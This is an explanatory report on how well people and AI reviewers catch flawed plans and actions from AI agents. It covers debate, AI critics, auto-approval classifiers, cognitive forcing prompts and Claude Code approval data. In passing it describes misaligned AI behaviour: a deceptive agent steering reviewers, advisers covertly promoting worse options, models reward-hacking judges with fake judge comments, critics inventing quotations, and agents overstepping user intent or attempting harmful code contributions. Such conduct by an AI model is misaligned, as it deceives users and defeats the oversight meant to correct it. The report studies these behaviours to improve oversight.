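The trial assigned analysts' preferences by coin flip, so the preferences did not push the analysts as a group towards either recommendation. A deceptive agent's preferences would all point the same way. It could reach the recommendation it wanted by arguing honestly for one defensible option at each step, and a reviewer who looked for errors would find none, however skilled she was. She would need to ask how the result changes under the other options, which Turner thinks analysts should be able to explain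 before they sign.

People also follow advice to choose clearly worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser, and some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. Those advisers raised the odds that participants preferred the promoted option by a factor of roughly five to eight, and between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. The participants had less expertise than the analysts, but unlike the analysts, they had a better option to find.

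### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Reviewing a plan usually means predicting whether it will work. The best test of such predictions is to have experts rate plans, carry out the plans whatever their ratings, and compare the ratings with the results. This is expensive, so few people have done it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test on research ideas about language models in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

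In an earlier study, experts rated ideas written by human researchers and by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and preferred the AI's. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea on a topic they knew. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the central method. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the finished projects on the same ten-point scales.

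| Average score | Human ideas: before → after | Change | AI ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' on all four scales. A tougher standard for finished papers can't explain this, because the same reviewers judged both groups. After the work, the human ideas scored higher on every scale, but when the analysis uses one average score per idea, those differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse. Anyone who had funded the AI ideas for their higher initial ratings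 would have gained nothing by it.

The ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would turn out best. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. AI ideas with higher excitement scores before the work tended to get lower ones after it. With so few ideas, these figures are imprecise, and the true correlation between overall scores could be as high as about 0.3 for AI ideas and nearly 0.6 for human ones.

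Some of the weakness comes from disagreement between reviewers, which would exist even if they were reading finished work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. About half the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. At that level of noise, the average scores from two panels of four reviewers would still correlate at about 0.8, so disagreement alone is unlikely to explain correlations near zero.

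The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation, which is that they often assumed an idea would work and rated how exciting that would be. "This is pretty hard to predict," one wrote, adding that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. Once the work was done, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or had never been properly compared with others, problems they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

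AI ideas also promised work that was hard to deliver. One proposed having native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted that as a weakness. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions, so unrealistic promises explain only part of the fall. A reviewer could have checked such promises in advance by asking, for example, who would recruit the native speakers and what they would cost. Another AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

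The ideas were all about prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and a newer one may propose ideas that work more often. That wouldn't make the reviewers better at predicting which ideas will work, and a model that writes better could make its weak ideas harder to spot.

### Forecasting behaviour and choosing grants

Experts have had mixed success at predicting the results of plans made by people. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives, including various rates of pay and appeals to charity. The academics' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics who were more senior or more often cited were no more accurate than the others. The academics forecast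 the amount of effort more accurately than non-experts did, but non-experts ranked the incentives just as well. A reviewer choosing between plans only needs to rank them, and expertise added little to that ability.

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021), by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, tested 54 programmes meant to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Teams of scientists designed them, and 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. Independent judges could not predict which programmes would work best.

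The typing task was much easier to forecast than the gym programmes. DellaVigna and Pope had shown their experts the results of three other incentives, and people predictably work harder when they earn more. The gym programmes were all plausible, and the differences between them were fairly small. A reviewer who compares an agent's three best migration plans is in a similar position to the gym judges, because the agent has already dropped the obviously bad ones. But she may only have to spot the plan that would lose data. Neither study tested whether people can do that, since the worst gym programme only failed to bring people to the gym.

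Grant reviewers read detailed plans, as an AI's reviewer does, and funders have tracked the results for decades. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after accounting for applicants' previous records. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data in 2016 and found that, among grants scoring in the top 20%, scores were poor at distinguishing more productive projects from less productive ones. Reviewers may also disagree too much for a single score to mean much. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the same agency and found no agreement about which were better.

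These findings are compatible, because all the grants in the data had won funding. If *r* is the correlation between scores and results across all proposals, and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among the funded ones divided by that among all proposals, then under the usual assumptions the correlation among funded proposals is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

If scores are normally distributed and a funder accepts the top fifth of proposals, the standard deviation of scores among funded proposals is about 0.47 times that among all proposals (*u* ≈ 0.47). A correlation of 0.5 between scores and citations across all proposals would then appear as only about 0.26 among the funded ones. Reviewers could therefore be fairly good at rejecting hopeless proposals and still look almost useless at ranking the rest. Citations are also a crude measure of good research, and a high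 score might itself attract attention to a project.

A company that reviews AI plans also sees results only for the plans it approved. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas regardless of their scores. Their near-zero correlations are therefore harder to explain away than the grant reviewers' weak ones, although they come from far fewer projects.

### When experts and AI disagree

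Experts can do better once the work is finished, but how much better depends on what they are judging. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI research papers that weren't yet public. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. They gave one submission 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and were confident in their verdicts.

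The agent did all the engineering without help. It also proposed directions that closely resembled the ones the original authors took, so a reviewer would have had good reason to approve its plan. It went wrong later, when it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented the failure as a discovery. It gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. With a plan like this, a reviewer would need to approve the first experiments and then check the results before the agent drew any conclusions.

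The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. There were also only two projects. But the agent had sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same problems as the authors, so prejudice is unlikely to explain the rejections. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats.

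In one case from theoretical physics, a disagreement between AI and experts could have been the experts' fault. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, who wrote each question to have a single checkable answer and supplied that answer. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3. After the runs, an automated check of the answers showed that two questions had left a convention open, a judgement call the specialists had overlooked. The graders therefore accepted the different choices that the AI agents had made. If they had used a key that allowed only one convention, they could have marked a sound answer wrong.

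Whom to believe in a disagreement depends on how often each side is wrong. If an AI errs at a rate *a* and an expert at a rate *h*, and both errors are rare and independent, then

$$\text{share of disagreements in which the expert is wrong} \approx \frac{h}{h+a}.$$

If the AI got 2% of calculations wrong and the expert got 4% wrong (the expert's rate is invented), the expert would be wrong in about two-thirds of the cases where they disagreed. A reviewer who always overruled the AI would then make the results worse. An expert's rejection deserves much more trust on open-ended research, where the agent failed both times.

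A physicist who disagrees with an AI's answer can repeat the calculation to find out who was wrong, but repeating a decision to reject a research proposal or a hospital reorganisation doesn't show whether it was correct. If a reviewer rejects a good plan, the plan never runs, so no evidence of the mistake appears. If she approves a bad one, its failure may show up, unless it is the kind of hidden error that Bowkis and colleagues expect from AI research. To measure both kinds of mistake, an organisation would have to carry out a random sample of the plans its reviewers reject, on a small enough scale to undo any damage.

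## Experiments on helping the reviewer

In the experiments on agents' work, reviewers mostly worked without help and caught between 13% and 54% of the bad plans, commands and results. Researchers have tried to help reviewers by making them stop and think, giving them AI critics, having two AIs argue in front of them, and letting an AI make most of the decisions.

### Making people think before they accept

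A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people reason about a machine's advice before they can accept it. Some hospitals use a similar method, with checklists that ask doctors to name an alternative diagnosis. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice on single decisions, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating.

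Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions on AI-written plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (January 2026). The 214 participants each did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. An AI had written a plan for each task and a draft that followed it. One plan contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, one had irrelevant extra steps, and two had no planted error. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, responded to any prompts, then rated them again and wrote feedback.

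One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance (accepting flawed work) was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only the difference between these two groups was significant. The assumptions group didn't do significantly better than people who just clicked "Proceed", so the trial doesn't establish that the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt. The researchers' conclusion that the prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong.

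The effect on trust is also uncertain. People in the assumptions group changed their readiness ratings more often than people without a prompt, but the gap was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individual differences. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so more changes don't necessarily mean better-placed trust.

A regression in the paper's appendix seems to contradict the main result. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, the lowest of any group, and at 52% for people without a prompt. The regression most likely predicts wrong answers instead of right ones, since it also reverses another main result by making the flawed tasks look easier than the flawless ones. If so, the true figures would be 67% and 48%, a large benefit from the prompt. That difference is far from significant in one of the paper's own tests, however, so the prompt is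 promising but unproven.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how it might help. Only four read the plan first, and five went straight to the draft. The prompts made people look at steps they had skipped, and one participant noticed that the AI had assumed information the task never supplied. An engineer who asked what the last step of the database migration assumes might likewise realise that equal row counts don't prove the dates are right. In the experiment, though, the model that wrote the plans also wrote the assumptions people could choose from. They could type their own, but someone who only picks from the list will miss any assumption the model left out.

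### Critics that point out flaws

An AI critic searches for flaws, and the reviewer then has to decide whether each one is real. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained models to criticise AI-written code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than unaided people. On code with natural errors, their critiques were preferred to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

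Recent AI systems can find many errors in long documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they all caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. This is a problem for plan review, because the flaw in the migration plan is also an omission, a missing step for checking the dates.

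Litvak didn't measure false positives, so a system that flagged every sentence would have scored perfectly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured them by including clean copies of papers. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and half of the false positives concerned mathematics. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), a test on user interfaces, found rates of 17% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT, compared with 0–14% for human inspectors. The AIs often objected to label alignment or colour shades that were fine.

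In the first section's example, most of a critic's warnings would be false too. If the critic flags 80% of the 20 harmful plans and 10% of the 980 good ones, the engineer gets 114 flagged plans, of which 98 are fine. This could still help her a lot, since reading only the flagged plans gives her almost nine times as long for each one as reading all 1,000. But it depends on how specific the warnings are. She can check in a minute whether a particular customer's birthday has changed, while a warning that the plan "may cause data quality issues" would leave her to find the flaw herself.

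A critic may make a reviewer check less, but it can also make verdicts more accurate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker AI models to judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, judges gave more accurate verdicts when they heard from a critic as well as the model that wrote the answer. They accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as they did without a critic.

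In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and once the judge had a critique to read, it relied on the critique without verifying it and checked answers far less often. Five pairings of AI models can't establish how people behave, but Skitka's students made the same mistake when they followed instructions that their gauges contradicted.

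### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people judging them. Two AIs take turns defending opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. If developers use debate for training, they reward the winner and penalize the loser, so each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

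Honesty should win because a false conclusion has to go wrong somewhere, and the opponent needs to find only one such place. Suppose an AI's case for the migration plan has 1,000 steps. The AI presents it as ten claims, each resting on ten smaller claims, which in turn rest on ten steps each. Its opponent disputes one claim, then one of the smaller claims beneath it, then a single step, such as "every date keeps its value in the new format". The engineer can check that step without following the other 999. With *b* claims at each level, a debate about *N* steps needs only about

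$$\log_b N$$

such choices, which is 3 here and would be 6 for an argument of a million steps.

The difficulty with debate is that the honest side has to know which step is false. A dishonest AI may be able to construct an obfuscated argument, a long argument whose flaw neither side can find, even if its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong. If the argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw, an opponent who disputes a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The opponent could also say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest AI could say the same about a sound argument. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version called prover–estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Their case for it is mathematical and depends on assumptions about the arguments.

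In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues recount that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. Plan review is partly like the first case, since an agent may have read thousands of files that the engineer hasn't opened.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. One group chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers, and that group's accuracy went from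 51% to 49%.

The statistically significant improvement shows that debate moved people away from false beliefs, but there is only weak evidence that it left them more accurate than chance. The percentages imply 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, there would be about a 9% chance of at least 53 right answers. The difference in accuracy between these judges and the people with a single adviser could also be due to chance.

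When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. Judges who were very confident were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, those with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only about a quarter of all judges.

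A skilled debater can exploit people's weaknesses as judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding, a logical fallacy or heavy emphasis on early information. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick.

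The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debate might contain weaker ones. But they wrote the tricks by following a recipe, and an AI trained against human judges might find better ones. Participants as a group did little better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Part of that gap may come from the stories themselves, since every version of a story used the same speaking order.

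Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may simply have been more careful people, but the result suggests that it may help to tell judges to ask for things they can check. In a debate about the migration, judges would look at converted records before considering which AI argued better.

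Debate might also improve the plans that reach the reviewer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a critic stops a model from learning to produce work that only looks good. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text posing as comments from the judge or another participant.

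In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain was small, but it lasted, which matters because nobody can tell when to stop training if the right answers are unknown.

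The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them, because only attacks earned a reward. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations. The word limit kept the contest balanced, but 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle flaw in a forty-page plan. All the judges in this experiment were AI models, and a person might fall for different tricks.

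### AI reviewers that decide most cases

Another approach is to let an AI do most of the reviewing. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or refuses the request in the user's place. Sessions therefore stop for human approval about 200 times less often. The second agent approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

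OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation warns that the reviewing agent can make mistakes and sees only requests to cross the boundary. After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user, so the user hears about some refusals but no approvals. She can reduce false alarms by overruling mistaken refusals, but she can't catch harmful actions that the reviewing agent approved. To raise the detection rate, the system would also have to send her some approved actions, chosen at random or because the reviewing agent was unsure.

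Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, but blocking a bad action doesn't mean that the task will then succeed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this in October 2026 with a simulated online shop, where agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. An AI supervisor followed each recorded run and could step in once, replacing an irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, with an action of its own. The researchers then restored the shop to its state just before that moment and let the original agent continue five times from the new action and five times from the old one. The score is

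$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{successes after the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes after the old action}}{5}.$$

The measure subtracts the agent's success rate without the supervisor's correction because agents sometimes recover by themselves. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts with the correction and three of five without it, the supervisor gets credit for 20 percentage points. The supervisors saw 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones, without knowing which were which.

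| AI supervisor | Failing runs interrupted (of 62) | Good runs interrupted (of 25) | Average repair on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 2 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 3 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 1 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 8 | 32.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 3 | 30.6 points |

All five supervisors had nearly perfect detection rates, but their interventions raised the success rate of failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted every failing run but repaired the fewest. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make the same mistake later.

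The same model did much better when the researchers told it that a run had failed and let it study the whole record, achieving a repair of 45.2 points on the same runs. A company that chose a live supervisor for its skill at explaining past failures could therefore choose badly. The other three supervisors that took both tests showed no significant gap, so the gap may be specific to this model.

The agents were small models making unintentional mistakes in one simulated business, where needless interruptions did almost no harm. No people took part. If a supervisor referred a possible error to a person, that person would have to choose the correction, and the AI results suggest that choosing a correction is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

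### When planner and reviewer miss the same flaws

An AI reviewer is most useful when it notices what the planner overlooked. Let *p* be the share of potential flaws that the planner fails to notice while writing and *q* the share that the reviewer would miss. If the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

If the planner and the reviewer each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, 4% of the flaws remain after review. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% remain. With a correlation of 1, as might happen if a model reviewed its own plan without any new information, 20% remain because the review catches none of the flaws the planner missed. That reviewer would still catch 80% of randomly planted flaws, because the planner would never have left many of those in its plan.

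Models from different companies can share blind spots too. Canale and Soulis also asked 13 leading models to diagnose the 62 failed runs afterwards, and there were five runs that none of the models could repair. If the models' failures had been unrelated, all 13 would have failed on fewer than one run in 5,000. Some of the five runs may have contained several separate mistakes, which no single action could fix, so shared blind spots may not explain all five failures. The seven omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test are clearer evidence, since a reviewer could report a deleted piece of information.

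Christiano's supervisor is part of the same network as the planner, so it would probably share the planner's false assumptions as well as its knowledge. A reviewer from another developer might share fewer of the planner's blind spots but have less information about what the planner is doing. A company could use both, but it would have to decide what happens when they disagree.

Mixing models seems to help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. When the panel contained different models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Copies in a correct minority gave up the right answer about twice as often as copies in a mistaken minority adopted it. A company that runs seven copies of one reviewer and waits for them to agree may therefore become more confident in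 a verdict that is no more accurate.

New information can matter more than another opinion. In the migration, even a copy of the planner could find the error if it ran the conversion on real records and compared the dates. The result would come from the database, so it wouldn't depend on the model's assumptions. But someone has to think of running that test, and a model that overlooked the dates while planning might overlook them again while reviewing.

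### What the person still has to do

Each of these aids leaves some checking to the person. The assumptions prompt is useless to an engineer who can't recognise a bad assumption, and a critic's warning helps only if she finds out whether it is true. A person who handles only the rare cases an AI refers to her also faces Bainbridge's problem, because she gets little practice on ordinary plans but has to judge the strangest ones.

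Experts can miss an AI reviewer's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. They were better at spotting false positives (51%) than false negatives (40%). They seldom revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's output, changing 21% when it was wrong and 17% when it was right. Their ratings were therefore fairly independent of the AI, but the experts also gained little from it when it was right.

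Whether a reviewer remains an independent check depends on what she does when the critic finds nothing. Let *c* be the share of bad plans that the critic flags, *a* the share of those flagged plans that she then refuses, and *h* the share of unflagged bad plans that she catches herself. Together they catch

$$D = ca + (1-c)h.$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reviewer would catch 60% of bad plans alone and refuses 90% of the bad plans that the critic flags.

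| Kind of flaw | She still looks for herself (*h* = 60%) | She mostly relies on the critic (*h* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws, of which the critic flags 80% | 84% | 76% |
| Flaws that training or deception has fitted to the critic's blind spots, of which it flags 10% | 63% | 27% |

When plans have ordinary flaws, relying on the critic does little harm, and the reviewer does much better than she would alone. But if the planner has trained against the critic or is trying to deceive it, the critic doesn't flag most bad plans. A reviewer who has stopped looking for flaws herself then catches fewer than half as many bad plans as she would with no critic. A manager who had seen only the results for ordinary flaws might reasonably have told her to stop reading unflagged plans.

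A reviewer could protect her independence by writing down her objections before she sees the critic's, much as the *EduPanel* experts had their own ratings to compare with the AI's. This uses some of the time the critic was supposed to save. A company could test whether it is worth the time by planting flaws that it knows its critic misses and counting how many its reviewers catch.

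## Records from workplaces and agencies that require human review

An organisation can learn something from records of what its reviewers approve and refuse in ordinary work, even if it never plants flaws in proposals to test them. These decisions have real consequences, which decisions in the experiments seldom had. But nobody knows for certain which proposals were bad, so anyone who uses the records needs another way to tell whether the reviewers were right.

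### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. The company suspects that many users approve requests by reflex. That is plausible, since its 1,053 paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But the 97% figure is weak evidence of reflexive approval, because nearly all the requests users approved may have been harmless.

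Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, so the share they refuse has also fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become more reliable. Many users had also told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. If those were mostly routine, the remaining prompts should have been for more questionable actions, and equally careful users would have refused more of them.

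The high rejection rate for plans doesn't show that reviewers catch harmful ones, because people often reject a plan when they would prefer a different one. Sending the agent back to keep planning takes a few minutes and does no damage. The user may want a smaller change or another software library, or she may have realised that her request was vague. If 2% of plans were harmful, as in the first section's example, and users rejected every one of them, harmful plans would still make up only about 5% of the rejections (2 in 39).

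The gap between 39% and 3% suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a prompt. Reviewers have to read a plan to find anything wrong with it, but the gap doesn't show that they identify the dangerous plans. In He and colleagues' experiment, people distrusted correct plans as often as flawed ones. Anthropic could learn more by asking a sample of users why they rejected a plan.

Many users had largely given up approving actions before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions began with approval prompts off. About 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of those who used the tool in a terminal had written their own rules to let some commands through, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules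 let any Python program run, which in practice allows any action.

On 14 August, automated approval became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the user may not have reviewed an action for hours, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

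### Harm under manual and automated approval

Anthropic also compared how much harm got through under manual and automated approval. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 out of 10 for severity. Harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions under automated approval. The rate was higher under manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

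These are real harms in real projects, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the study with paid testers. But users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses automated approval for most of his work but switches it off and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do this, the manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a mistake destroys something important, and they could show more serious harm even if people were the better reviewers.

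The percentages also depend on which sessions the monitoring flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 sessions in each involved serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both. This could happen if, for instance, the monitoring is more likely to flag a session in which the classifier blocked a command. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

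It also does not report whether a person saw each harmful action in the manual sessions. A user who had written a rule allowing any Python program would never have received a prompt about a harmful one. Automated approval sets such broad rules aside, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that nobody checked in the manual sessions. Checking those commands benefits the user, but that part of the advantage is weak evidence about human judgement.

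Other differences could bias the comparison in favor of manual approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under automated approval than under the old default. If the automated sessions contained more actions, they also had more chances to go wrong. The figures are decent evidence that automated approval did no worse than people did in their usual use of the prompts, but they don't show how it compares with someone who reads each prompt.

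In an earlier article, Anthropic reported testing its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few actions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were in the set because an employee had refused them, so people had caught at least those. Anthropic wrote that for a user who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

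In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Because users know what they meant and a classifier has to infer it, people may be most useful as reviewers when the question is whether an action matches their own intentions, and less useful when it is whether a command is dangerous.

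Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier, which sees only the user's messages and the actions themselves. The company worried that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the classifier did worse on its test of overreaching. A person reviewing a plan, by contrast, sees almost nothing but the agent's own account of what it will do and why.

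### Reviewing finished code and reports

The companies in Vorwerck's article have moved much of their human review to the end of the work. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when he needs to. One ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone reviews before they take effect. He approves actions himself when Claude comments on other people's code in his name. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, also requires the agent to ask before messaging other people.

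These people seem to have thought about which mistakes they could undo. A bad code change can be held in a pull request, but a message can't be unsent and a damaged live database may not be recoverable. However, Anthropic chose the three companies to promote its product, and the article doesn't report how many faults their reviewers find in the finished code.

The amount of code that people have to review is easier to measure. Anthropic says that people at its business customers who use automated approval produce about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers' hours stay the same, each pull request gets 20% less of their time. These users chose the setting, so the increase may partly reflect who they are. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the code or of the review.

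Outside software, the imbalance between writing and reviewing can be larger. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report what managers said at a panel discussion for business students in New Zealand. The drafter of a report used to do about 80% of the work, and the expert reviewer did the rest. With generative AI, the drafter can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the reviewer now does more than 80% of the work. If a careful review takes five hours, one drafter could create one to two weeks of reviewing in a morning.

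Some reviewers cope by letting things through. Tate and Yang also heard of experts who burned out and left, and they warn that companies may replace such experts with junior staff who are more willing to trust what AI writes. This is testimony from a few managers and doesn't measure how often it happens, but it suggests how a company could keep a reviewer's signature on every document while the reviews get worse each year.

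Human review of finished code sometimes stops a serious attack. In July 2026, a human maintainer rejected a harmful contribution to a public software project from an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The report adds that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

### Child-welfare screeners and wrong risk scores

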